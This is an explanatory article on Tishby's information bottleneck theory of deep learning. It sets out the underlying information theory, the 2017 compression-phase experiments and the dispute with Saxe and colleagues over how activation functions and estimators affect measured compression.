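# Tishby's information bottleneck theory of deep learning and the dispute over its claims

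## The information bottleneck method and the information plane

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning is a proposed explanation of why deep neural networks, programs made of layers of simple units and tuned by training on examples, perform well on new data. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that a network first learns to predict its training labels, then spends most of its training discarding information about its inputs, and that this discarding is largely why it performs well on new data. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues replied that the discarding depends on the function each unit applies and on the method used to measure information, and that networks that discard no information can still perform well on new data.

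Both sides of the dispute take their terms from *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999), which proposed a way to compress a signal while keeping the information it carries about another variable. The method belongs to information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s.

### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

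Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

the average uncertainty about X before anyone looks. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.58 bits. A coin with two heads has none, since nobody learns anything by tossing it, and a coin that lands heads three times in four comes out at 0.81 bits.

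Now let someone observe a second variable T. Write H(X|T) for the uncertainty about X that remains on average. The mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

If a friend rolls a fair die and reports only whether the number is even, three equally likely faces remain. The report reduces the uncertainty from 2.58 bits to 1.58, so it provides 1 bit of information about the roll. Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that knowing X removes as much uncertainty about T as knowing T removes about X, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

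Mutual information is also an average over possible observations, so a single observation can leave the observer less certain than before. Suppose a lamp lights whenever at least one of two fair coins lands heads. The lamp is on three times in four, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. Learning that the first coin fell tails raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, while learning that it fell heads reduces it to zero. The average uncertainty after seeing the first coin is 0.5 bits, so the mutual information between that coin and the lamp is 0.31 bits.

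Suppose next that someone computes T from X alone, perhaps with some randomness of their own, and has no other access to a third variable Y. The three then form a Markov chain, Y → X → T: once X is known, T adds nothing about Y. The information that X holds about Y splits into two parts,

I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T),

where the last term is what X would still reveal about Y to someone who already had T. That term cannot be negative, so I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). This is the data processing inequality. A filter that sharpens a blurred photograph of a page may make the letters easier to read, but it cannot add evidence about which letters were on the page. The same reasoning from the other end of the chain gives I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T).

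The two sides are equal when processing loses no information about Y, as with any invertible map. For example, converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves its mutual information with tomorrow's rainfall unchanged, because the inequality applies to both the conversion and its reverse.

But a map can also lose a great deal about X and nothing about Y. Someone who wants to estimate a coin's bias from a hundred tosses needs only the number of heads, not their order. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, and they call it minimal when it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. In terms of mutual information, a minimal sufficient statistic has the smallest I(X;T) among all T with I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). Sufficient statistics are rarely this compact. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) point out in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine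 Learning* that, outside a special class of distributions called exponential families, the dimension of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample size. The information bottleneck relaxes the idea by allowing the summary to be random and to keep only part of the information about Y.

### Letting a second variable decide what matters

Shannon's theory deals with transmitting messages, not with how useful they are to the recipient. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek wanted to measure the useful information in a signal. Their main example was speech. A transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude lower than that of the sound wave, so one could compress a recording enormously without losing a word if one knew which features of the sound carry the words.

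Rate-distortion theory, the standard account of lossy compression, presupposes that knowledge. Let T be the compressed version of X, and let p(t|x) be the probability of encoding x as the codeword t. The mutual information I(X;T) is then the rate, the least number of bits per message that the code must spend. The user supplies a distortion function d(x,t), a penalty for letting t stand for x, and the theory finds the lowest rate that keeps the average penalty within a limit. The best code has the form

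p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β d(x,t)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1 and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Everything therefore hangs on d. Squared error between sound waves, for instance, would punish a change of pitch that leaves every word intact. Nobody can write down the correct distortion for speech, and Tishby and colleagues observed that to choose one arbitrarily is to choose the features arbitrarily.

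Their way out was to let a second variable Y decide. If the goal is to recognise words, Y is the transcript, and if the goal is to recognise the speaker, Y is the speaker's identity. The same recording then has different relevant parts, and no one has to list them by hand. For proteins, X might be the sequence and Y the folded shape. (The mathematical problem was not wholly new: Witsenhausen and Wyner had posed a version of it in 1975, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note, as a tool for a different question in information theory.)

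The task is to find the encoder p(t|x) that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term penalizes the information T keeps about X, and the second rewards the information it keeps about Y. The number β is the most bits about X worth keeping in exchange for one bit about Y. At β = 0 the second term vanishes, and mapping every input to a single codeword minimizes the objective. The same holds for every β below 1, because T never holds more information about Y than about X, so the objective cannot fall below zero, its value when T is constant. As β grows, the solution becomes more detailed. Tishby and colleagues describe the limit as arbitrarily detailed, though the objective still penalizes every bit about X that is irrelevant to Y.

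The optimal encoder satisfies three equations at once:

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x)

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|t)

The second equation gives how often each codeword occurs, and the third gives what the codeword implies about Y, with p(x|t) following from the encoder by Bayes' rule. The first has the shape of the rate-distortion solution, with D in place of the distortion. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another:

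D[p ‖ q] = Σ p(y) log (p(y)/q(y)).

The divergence is zero when the target has the same probabilities given the input as given its codeword. If rain is 90 per cent likely given an input but only 50 per cent likely given its codeword, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

Nobody put this divergence in by hand, and the split of I(X;Y) given earlier shows where it comes from. The part of the relevant information that T misses, I(X;Y|T), equals the divergence D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)] averaged over inputs and codewords, an identity that Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) use in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*. Since the data fix I(X;Y), maximising I(T;Y) and minimising that average are the same thing, and the objective differs only by a constant from

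I(X;T) + β × (average of D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]).

This is the quantity that rate-distortion theory minimises, with the divergence as the penalty. Two inputs count as similar if they give similar distributions over Y, however different they look or sound. An ordinary distortion function stays fixed during the search for a code, but here the penalty depends on p(y|t), which itself depends on the encoder, so the equations define the solution only implicitly.

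These equations can be solved iteratively, starting with a fixed number of codewords and a guessed encoder. Each iteration computes p(t) and p(y|t) from the encoder, uses them to compute the divergences, and substitutes these into the first equation to get a new encoder. No step can raise the objective in its second form, which is never negative, so the procedure converges. It need not converge to the best solution, because the objective is convex in each of the three distributions separately but not jointly, and different initial guesses may lead to different solutions.

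All of this assumes that X and Y take finitely many values and that their joint distribution p(x,y) is known. Tishby and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating it from data. An exact solution also exists when X and Y are jointly Gaussian. For complicated distributions, however, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy judged that the bottleneck problem seems impossible to solve even numerically, and that it is harder still when only samples are available.

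### An example with two fair bits

Let X be two independent fair bits and let Y be the first of them. Then H(X) = 2 bits and I(X;Y) = 1 bit. Four candidates for T give the following values.

| T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at β = 0.5 | at β = 1 | at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits (T = X) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Second bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
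| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best representation is the one with the lowest value. At β = 0.5 the constant is best, because a bit about Y lowers the value by less than storing that bit raises it. At β = 1 the constant and the first bit tie at zero, and at β = 2 the first bit is best. Keeping both bits is not optimal at any β, because it stores one more bit than keeping the first alone and adds no information about Y. The first bit is the minimal sufficient statistic.

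The iteration also finds these answers. Suppose there are two codewords, a and b, and the initial encoder only slightly favours the right one, sending an input to a with probability 0.6 if the first bit is 0 and 0.4 if it is 1. Under the three equations, a probability q of choosing the right codeword becomes q^β / (q^β + (1 − q)^β) after one round. At β = 2, the probability rises from 0.6 to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, and approaches 1, so T becomes a copy of the first bit. At β = 0.5, it falls to 0.55 and approaches 0.5, where T is a coin flip independent of X. At β = 1, it stays at 0.6. An encoder that starts at exactly 0.5 stays there at every β, including β = 2, where a better solution exists, so even in a problem this small, convergence does not guarantee the optimum.

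The encoder stuck at 0.6 has I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = 0.03 bits, so at β = 1 its objective is also zero, and it ties with the constant, the first bit and a continuum of other encoders. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that this happens whenever X determines Y completely. The highest attainable I(T;Y) then rises linearly with I(X;T) until both equal H(Y), and is flat after that. Every point on the slope ties at β = 1, and for every larger finite β the corner where the slope ends is the only optimum. As β gradually increases, the optimal code therefore jumps from keeping no information to keeping everything relevant to Y, rather than becoming steadily richer.

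Classification is often of this kind, since a photograph of a cat usually has one correct label. When Kolchinsky and colleagues varied β on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they recovered only three solutions: no compression, the corner, and a constant. They could reach the points in between by squaring I(X;T) in the objective, but those points need not be interesting. One optimal code on the slope outputs the correct label some of the time and a fixed symbol otherwise, so it compresses by discarding information at random, without grouping anything together. A little noise in the labels does not help much, because the solutions still cluster around the corner.

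### Network layers in the information plane

Tishby and Zaslavsky carried the method over to deep networks. In the simplest kind of network each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it, and each layer sees only the layer before. Let X be the input, say the pixels of an image, Y the correct label, and Ŷ the network's prediction. The layers then extend the chain:

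Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → Ŷ.

Each T here is a representation, the activity of a whole layer treated as one random variable. The information plane plots each T with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. In the two-bit example, a T that keeps both bits is at (2,1), one that keeps only the first bit is at (1,1), one that keeps only the second is at (1,0), and a constant T is at (0,0).

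By the data processing inequality, neither coordinate can increase from one layer to the next. A trained network therefore appears as a path that starts at the input, in the upper right, and never moves right or up. If the network classifies every example correctly, the path must be level. The last layer then determines the label, so every earlier layer must also hold all H(Y) bits about it, and the layers can differ only in how much information they retain about the input. As the weights change during training, each layer traces its own curve through the plane.

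Reducing a layer to two numbers lets one compare networks of different sizes and designs without asking what any single unit does, because invertible relabelling does not affect mutual information. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged that this invariance is also a serious drawback, because for a deterministic rule it hides how hard the rule is to compute. If Y had been the parity of the two bits (whether they differ) rather than the first bit, its minimal sufficient statistic would have been at the same point, (1,1), although a single unit can compute the first bit but not the parity. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby therefore made the label slightly random, with probabilities that depend on how close an input lies to the boundary between the classes.

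A real network's coordinates in the information plane have to be estimated, because nobody knows p(x,y) for photographs or speech. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) warn in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* that these estimates depend heavily on the estimator. In a network that computes continuous values without noise, I(X;T) is typically infinite until someone rounds the values or adds noise.

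For each value of I(X;T) there is a greatest attainable I(T;Y), and these maxima form the optimal curve of the information bottleneck, which no network can exceed. The curve starts at (0,0) and never rises above I(X;Y). Each further bit about the input adds at most as much information about the label as the bit before it. Where the curve bends smoothly, its slope at the solution for a given β is 1/β. The curve depends only on p(x,y), not on the architecture or training method, which is why even Saxe and colleagues describe it as an ideal against which one can compare any of them. A layer's vertical distance below the curve is the additional information about the label that another representation could have kept with the same I(X;T). Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that training brings this distance close to zero.

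## Tishby's case that deep networks learn by compressing their input

In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the bottleneck method to deep networks and argued that a network's layers should approach the optimal curve. They had no measurements and reasoned from the purpose of training. Most of the entropy of a photograph has nothing to do with its label, so the best network would keep only an approximate minimal sufficient statistic of the input. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks already do this under ordinary training, and proposed an explanation.

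### The 2015 proposal

Since no layer can recover label information that an earlier one has lost, Tishby and Zaslavsky wanted each layer to preserve as much information about Y as possible while taking as little as possible from its predecessor. With T₀ standing for the input, they scored layer i by

I(Tᵢ₋₁;Tᵢ) + β I(Y;Tᵢ₋₁|Tᵢ),

which is the information the layer takes from the previous one plus β times the label information it loses. A low score is good. The score applies to any hidden layer, whereas a measure such as squared error can judge only the output. They expected β to fall with depth, so that early layers would protect label information and later layers would accept some loss in return for a shorter description.

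They drew the path they expected a typical network to follow through the information plane, some way off the optimal curve, and labelled it hypothetical. They saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the optimum, and called for new ones built on the bottleneck equations. Getting closer to the curve, they thought, would also require some randomness in the step from one layer to the next, which ordinary networks do not have. Their reason for wanting compression was a bound on what a network can learn from a finite sample.

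The proposal included a conjecture about why networks need layers. A single unit computes a weighted sum, so it can separate two classes only with a flat boundary. Such a boundary can be optimal when the inputs are independent of one another within each class. The pixels of a photograph are not, so hidden layers have to transform the data until a flat boundary works. The optimal bottleneck solution changes its structure abruptly at certain values of β, for instance when one codeword splits into two, which happens at β = 1 in the two-bit example. Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that the same correlations in the data determine where these changes occur and where flat boundaries fail, and they conjectured that the best places for layers are just past the changes. The 2017 paper returned to this idea only as a possible reason why different layers stop at different points in the plane.

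### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby built a task small enough to enumerate, so they didn't have to guess p(x,y). The input is 12 binary digits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. This gives 4,096 equally likely patterns, so H(X) is 12 bits. Patterns that can be turned into each other by rotating the sphere have the same label probabilities. Rotations divide the patterns into 64 groups, so a layer that kept only the group would need at most 6 of the 12 bits and lose no information about the label. For each pattern, the labelling rule computes a number that rotation doesn't change, subtracts a threshold, and converts the result into the probability that the label is 1. The threshold makes the two labels about equally common, and the conversion is steep enough that most labels are nearly certain, so I(X;Y) is about 0.99 bits.

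The networks had up to seven hidden layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, although one caption in the paper gives the widths as 12-10-8-6-4-2-1. Each hidden unit applied tanh, a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. Training used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly measures the error on a small random batch of examples and shifts every weight a little to reduce it. An epoch is one pass through the training examples. The error measure, cross-entropy, penalizes a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Reducing it tends to raise I(T;Y), so a gain in label information is expected. But nothing in the training objective rewarded a fall in I(X;T), and training included no penalty on large weights or other method of simplifying the network.

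They measured information by binning. They divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals, recorded which interval each unit's output fell in, and treated the list of intervals as the layer's state. Because they could run all 4,096 patterns through the network, the calculation on the rounded outputs had no sampling error. With the weights fixed, each pattern leads to exactly one state, so I(X;T) equals the entropy of the states. It is 12 bits if every pattern has its own state and 11 bits if the patterns share states in pairs. A layer of 12 units has 30¹² possible states, far more than there are patterns, while the layer of two units has only 900. Compression in this experiment therefore means that patterns that used to lead to different states come to lead to the same one.

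Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks, each with different random starting weights and a different random training sample. At the start, the layers far from the input held little information about the label. During the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred epochs, label information rose in every layer. During the compression phase, which took up most of the remaining training, the layers lost information about the input. Training ran to about 9,000 epochs in total. The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended near the same points, even though their weights had little in common. They concluded that many different networks perform equally well, and that interpreting single neurons is therefore meaningless.

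The effect of compression depended on the size of the training sample. The paper compares networks trained on 5, 45 and 85 per cent of the patterns, or roughly 205, 1,843 and 3,482 of them, with label information measured over all 4,096. The fitting phase looked much the same for all three. With the larger samples, the layers then lost information about the input while their label information mostly kept rising. With 5 per cent, compression destroyed much of the label information they had just gained. The paper attributes this to overfitting, which stopping training early can avoid. A network trained on 205 patterns can merge inputs that the full rule distinguishes, because its training labels don't require it to keep them apart.

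Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes a revised version of the experiment with samples from 3 to 85 per cent of the data. The layers nearest the input hardly changed, since even random weights preserve most of the information there. The deeper layers ended with more information about the label as the sample grew. The middle layers also ended with more information about the input, because more of its details turn out to matter when the sample is larger. So the theory does not predict that a better network always compresses more.

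### From noisy gradients to compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that the randomness of SGD causes compression. For each layer, they compared the average gradient, which sets the average change in the weights, with how much the gradient varied from batch to batch. Early in training, the average was much larger than the variation, and the weights moved steadily towards lower error. They call this phase drift. At about epoch 350, the variation became larger than the average. The error had almost stopped falling, so the gradients from different batches had little direction in common, and the weights began to move almost at random. They call this phase diffusion, and it began at about the point where the layers stopped fitting and started to compress.

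Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that diffusion of the weights leads to compression. Random steps change the weights, but a step that spoils the predictions produces a large gradient that reverses it. The weights therefore wander among settings with roughly the same low error. By a standard result in physics, such a walk eventually approaches the distribution with the highest entropy possible at that error. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby inferred that this also maximizes H(X|T), the remaining uncertainty about the input. Since H(X) stays at 12 bits, I(X;T) must then fall. T keeps its information about the label because losing it would raise the error.

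The inference from the weights to the inputs is the weak step. High entropy in the weights means that training could have ended at many settings of the weights. But a layer computes with one setting at a time, and a randomly chosen setting can still produce different activity for different inputs. The thesis itself reports that random weights preserve most of the information in the early layers.

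Shwartz-Ziv tried to supply the missing step with a bound, worked out with Tishby and Amichai Painsky. It divides the weights into their values at the end of drift, W*, and the random displacement δW that has built up since. The next layer then receives W*T, which the derivation treats as a signal, plus δW·T, which it treats as noise. For wide layers both parts are approximately Gaussian, and the formula for a noisy Gaussian channel limits the information that gets through to

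½ Σ log₂(1 + Aᵢ/λᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the strength of the signal in direction i and λᵢ the strength of the noise. If the signal in some direction is three times as strong as the noise, the limit is 1 bit, and if the noise then grows fourfold the limit falls to 0.4 bits. Noise grows mainly in directions that do not affect the error, so the information lost should be mainly irrelevant. The bound makes no use of the activation function, and the thesis accordingly presents compression as a consequence of diffusion in any network.

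However, δW·T is noise only to someone who does not know δW. Once the weights are fixed, δW·T is a function of the previous layer, just as W*T is, and can carry information about that layer. The bound therefore limits how well one can recover W*T, but it does not necessarily limit I(X;T) when the weights are known, which is what the 2017 experiment measured.

The experiments in the thesis are stronger evidence that the two events are linked than that one causes the other. In a network of five tanh layers trained on MNIST, the gradients became noisy at almost the same iteration at which the measured information began to fall. Changing the batch size moved both points together, in a roughly linear relation. The theory predicts this, but it would also happen if both changes simply followed from the error levelling off. Saxe and colleagues later ran a more direct test by removing the noise altogether.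 Shwartz-Ziv did not estimate the mutual information for ResNet-32, a larger image network trained on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because of the scale of the problem. An upper bound on the mutual information fell during diffusion, but this does not establish that the mutual information itself fell.

### Why depth would speed up training

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that adding hidden layers shortens compression, which in their account takes up most of training. They trained networks with one to six hidden layers. The network with one hidden layer had not reached a high I(T;Y) even after 10,000 epochs, whereas with six hidden layers the output layer held all the relevant information within 400 epochs. Layers near the output compressed first, and a layer compressed faster when the layer before it had already compressed.

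Their explanation is that the time a random walk needs to raise entropy by ΔS grows exponentially with ΔS, so several small increases take far less time than one large one. An increase of 6 units in one layer takes on the order of e⁶ ≈ 403 steps, while three layers that each contribute 2 units take 3 × e² ≈ 22 steps, even if the increases happen one after another.

The thesis weakened this claim by replacing the exponential with a power law, in which K layers shorten training by a factor of K^(1/α), where α describes how fast the weights spread. Ordinary diffusion has α = 0.5, which gives a factor of K², and the exponential gain remains only for "ultra-slow" diffusion. The key step of the derivation is hard to follow, because its formula for the compression time decreases as the amount of compression grows. Taken literally, this would make many small steps slower than one large step. On the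 12-bit task, the measured time to reach 98 per cent accuracy fell with depth at a rate that fits α = 0.55, which implies about a 19-fold speedup for five layers over one, compared with 25-fold under K². These runs are good evidence that deeper networks trained faster on this task, but they do not show that quicker compression was the reason.

### Whether the layers reach the optimal curve

The 2017 paper's most ambitious claim is that trained layers end up close to the best possible representations. To test it, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the binned activity of each converged layer to compute p(y|t), the probability of each label given the layer's state. They put this into the first bottleneck equation, which gives the optimal encoder for any chosen β, and looked for the β whose encoder came closest to the layer's own. As Tishby and Zaslavsky had predicted, the layers were very near the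 optimal curve, the best-fitting β fell from layer to layer, and the slope of the curve at each layer roughly matched 1/β.

The layers' closeness to the curve is stronger evidence than their agreement with the equations. An encoder can satisfy the equations without being optimal, as the coin flip in the two-bit example does at β = 2, and the test chose β separately for each layer to give the best fit. The agreement can also only be approximate, because with softened labels an optimal encoder at finite β maps each input to several codewords, each with some probability, while a layer with fixed weights maps it to one.

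Kolchinsky and colleagues doubted that the pattern applied to ordinary classification. When each input has one correct label and the network makes no errors, its path through the plane is horizontal, so no layer can trade prediction for compression, and β no longer distinguishes the layers. The same holds if one measures the information on test data and the network makes no errors there. Networks often classify their whole training set correctly, so the objection applies to many real cases.

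Kolchinsky and colleagues acknowledged that their argument does not strictly cover the 2017 experiment, which used deliberately softened labels. With softened labels, the optimal curve bends smoothly and each β corresponds to a different point on it. But the softening was slight. The two labels were about equally common, so H(Y) was close to 1 bit, and an I(X;Y) of 0.99 bits leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that when labels are this close to certain, accurate layers can trade only a correspondingly small amount of prediction for compression. A steady fall in β with depth may therefore correspond to very small differences in how much an accurate network's layers retain about the label.

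In their own MNIST experiments, they trained a network for prediction alone, with a little noise added at one narrow layer. After training, that layer held about 11.5 bits of information about the image, although the digit's identity accounts for only 3.3, so ordinary training had not brought it near a minimal sufficient statistic. They measured this only at the end of training, so the result doesn't show whether the layer had held even more information earlier. They wrote that their argument about layers neither proves nor disproves that SGD favours compressed representations.

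Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that the compression phase and the convergence to the optimal curve could together explain the success of deep learning if both held for general networks and tasks. Beyond the 12-bit task, they had so far checked only the gradients, on MNIST. The idea still attracted wide attention. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, thought it might answer a major puzzle. In the same article, Saxe noted that some very large networks seem to generalize well without a long compression phase. Tishby told the magazine that "the most important part of learning is actually forgetting", and said that unpublished MNIST runs of a network with 330,000 connections had shown both phases and the same convergence.

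Later studies of other networks have not settled how general the two phases are. Spiridonov and colleagues cite an analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. The *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) present drift and diffusion as results about the networks and estimator used in the 2017 study. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) describes many published analyses as unreliable even for determining whether a compression phase exists.

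## The objection that compression depends on the activation function and the estimator

Much of this disagreement began with one change to the 2017 experiment. Saxe and colleagues used Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code to train the tanh network on the 12-bit task and saw the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, the function max(0, x), which is common in practical networks. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and no compression phase appeared. Both networks did well on patterns outside the training sample.

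### The ReLU experiment and its variations

ReLU's output has no upper limit, so bins between −1 and 1 would not have covered it. Saxe and colleagues therefore finished training the network, found the lowest and highest activity of any unit at any epoch, and divided that range into 100 equal bins. The output layer kept its two sigmoid units, whose output levels off at 0 and 1.

Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units, to rule out an effect of the tiny network or of binning. They used a kernel density estimator, which treats a layer's activity as if it contained Gaussian noise and computes the information from the distances between the responses to different images. The tanh network compressed, but the ReLU network did so only in its sigmoid output layer. A caption in the 2018 conference version reads as though the tanh network had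 not compressed either, which contradicts the text, and they corrected it in the 2019 journal version. The MNIST evidence is thin because computational demands limited them to a single training run.

On the 12-bit task they were able to do 50 runs. The kernel estimator again showed compression with tanh, though less than binning had, and none with ReLU. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), which flattens at both ends more slowly than tanh, produced modest compression. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smoothed ReLU, produced none. A third estimator, based on the distance from each response to its nearest neighbours, showed compression in several tanh layers and in no ReLU layer. The pattern is consistent, but all three methods measure activity on a scale that stays fixed during training, and the later replies depended on this.

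### How saturation lowers the measured information

Saxe and colleagues explained the difference with a network of three neurons: one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input X follows a standard normal distribution, and the hidden unit computes h = f(wX), where w is a single weight. Binning turns h into a discrete variable T. As in the 2017 experiment, I(X;T) is then the entropy of the binned activity. For an increasing function such as tanh, the probability that h lands in a bin with edges a and b is the probability that X lies between f⁻¹(a)/w and f⁻¹(b)/w. With tanh and 30 equal bins, the entropy takes these values:

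| Weight w | Inputs in the two end bins | I(X;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 |

With tanh and a small weight, the unit's activity stays near zero and occupies only a few bins. As the weight grows, the activity first spreads over all 30 bins and then piles up at the two ends, where tanh is flat. In the limit, only the input's sign can be recovered from the activity, which is 1 bit. With ReLU, the negative half of the inputs always falls in the bin at zero, while the positive half spreads over more and more bins of fixed width. Once the weight is large compared with the bin width, each doubling of the weight adds about half a bit, without limit.

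The model matters for real training because weights usually start small and grow. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so a network with small weights can compute only a linear function of its input, and some weights must grow for it to learn anything else. In the replication, the weights did grow, and the last three layers ended up with much of their activity in the top and bottom bins. Saturation also explains why Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw slow progress during compression. Where tanh is flat, changing a weight barely alters the output, so the gradients are small.

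A network with one hidden unit cannot show every way a network might lose information. In a larger network, several units might come to duplicate one another, or a layer might ignore some directions of the input. Saxe and colleagues acknowledged this and looked for such effects in linear networks with many units, but those networks did not compress either.

They also kept the tanh network and changed only the bins. Bins of equal width in a unit's summed input, rather than in its output, are narrower in output where tanh is flat, so large and very large inputs can still fall into different bins. With these bins, most layers of the same network no longer compressed. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout. Information fell only in the smallest layers near the output, close to the end of training, because saturation there had become too strong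 even for the machine's precision.

### Compression without random gradients

The diffusion account attributes compression to the randomness of SGD. Saxe and colleagues tested this by training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness in its updates because it computes each one from the whole training set. The tanh networks compressed about as much as they did under SGD, and the ReLU networks also behaved similarly under both methods. The compression seen in 2017 therefore does not require random gradients.

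The change from drift to diffusion is not enough to produce compression either. In ReLU networks on MNIST, and in linear networks, the gradients went from mostly consistent to mostly noisy without any compression phase. This weakens the timing evidence in Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, because the gradients change whether or not a layer compresses. The training method may still affect the amount of compression. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which SGD compressed the output layer more than Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

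Saxe and colleagues also criticized the theory's inference that widely spread weights imply uncertainty about the input. Suppose a unit computes wX, and training ends with w = 2 in one run and w = −7 in another. Anyone who knows w for a given run can divide the unit's output by w and recover X exactly.

### Why every finite value depends on bins or noise

A better estimator cannot resolve the dispute for a network without noise, because the mutual information between the input X and a layer's output T is usually infinite. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let T equal X. Dividing that range into two equal bins gives an estimate of 1 bit, 1,024 bins give 10 bits, and each further doubling adds another bit, so the estimate grows without limit. Geiger cites a proof that the mutual information is also infinite for continuous inputs and many common activation functions, including tanh.

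The 2017 task has only 4,096 possible inputs, so the information cannot exceed 12 bits. Tanh maps different sums to different values, and for almost any choice of weights, different input patterns produce different activity. Without rounding, the information is therefore 12 bits in every layer, before and after training. Similarly, if one treats a set of photographs as all the possible inputs, the information equals the logarithm of the number of photographs. In both cases the information stays constant during training, so it is as useless as an infinite value for detecting a compression phase.

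Researchers get a changing, finite value by adding noise or bins that the network itself does not use. Saxe and colleagues showed with a simple rescaling why this is a problem. Let the hidden unit compute h = cX, and let the next weight be 1/c. The output is X whatever the value of c, so the network computes the same function and generalizes equally well. Now add noise of variance 1 to h, for the measurement only. If X is standard normal,

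I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + c²),

which is 0.5 bits at c = 1 and 3.3 bits at c = 10. Reducing c from 10 to 1 would look like compression, although nothing about the network's behaviour had changed.

The example also undermines two properties that made the information plane attractive. Invertible relabelling should leave mutual information unchanged, but multiplying by 10 raises the measured value. The measured values also violate the data processing inequality. If one layer computes X and the next computes 10X, the measured information rises from 0.5 to 3.3 bits, because the noise added to the first layer is not passed to the second. Geiger describes a case from Schiemer and Ye, who binned the activations of a network in which a layer of 12 units followed a layer of two. The wider layer had more measured information about the input throughout training because it had more combinations of bins to occupy.

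### Replies about estimation

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the public forum OpenReview during the review of the conference paper. In a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", they accused the critics of estimating mutual information incorrectly and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then added the kernel and nearest-neighbour estimators and still found no compression with ReLU. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount this exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. Noshad and colleagues later applied their own estimator to the disputed ReLU case and saw both phases.

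Shwartz-Ziv explained the technical complaint more fully in the thesis. Tanh activity always lies between −1 and 1, so one set of bins can serve for the whole of training. ReLU activity can grow very large, so Shwartz-Ziv argued that the noise or bins should be adapted to each layer as training proceeds. Suppose the largest activity grows from 1 to 20. With 100 bins between 0 and 20, the early activity can occupy only five of them, and the measured information may rise later just because the numbers get bigger. The complaint is fair, because the rise in the ReLU networks depends on the measuring scale as much as the fall in the tanh networks does.

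Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) tried to remove this dependence in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*. One method placed the bin edges at percentiles of each layer's activity in each epoch, and another scaled the noise to the layer's largest activity. In the rescaling example, noise proportional to c would keep the information constant, as it should. Geiger reports that some ReLU networks then compressed, but the average over random starting weights showed no compression. Depending on those weights, the information could rise and then fall, fall and then rise, only rise, or stay the same. ReLU networks did compress when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, possibly because it left many units inactive. So compression can occur without a function that flattens at both ends, but these results do not support a fixed sequence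 of two phases.

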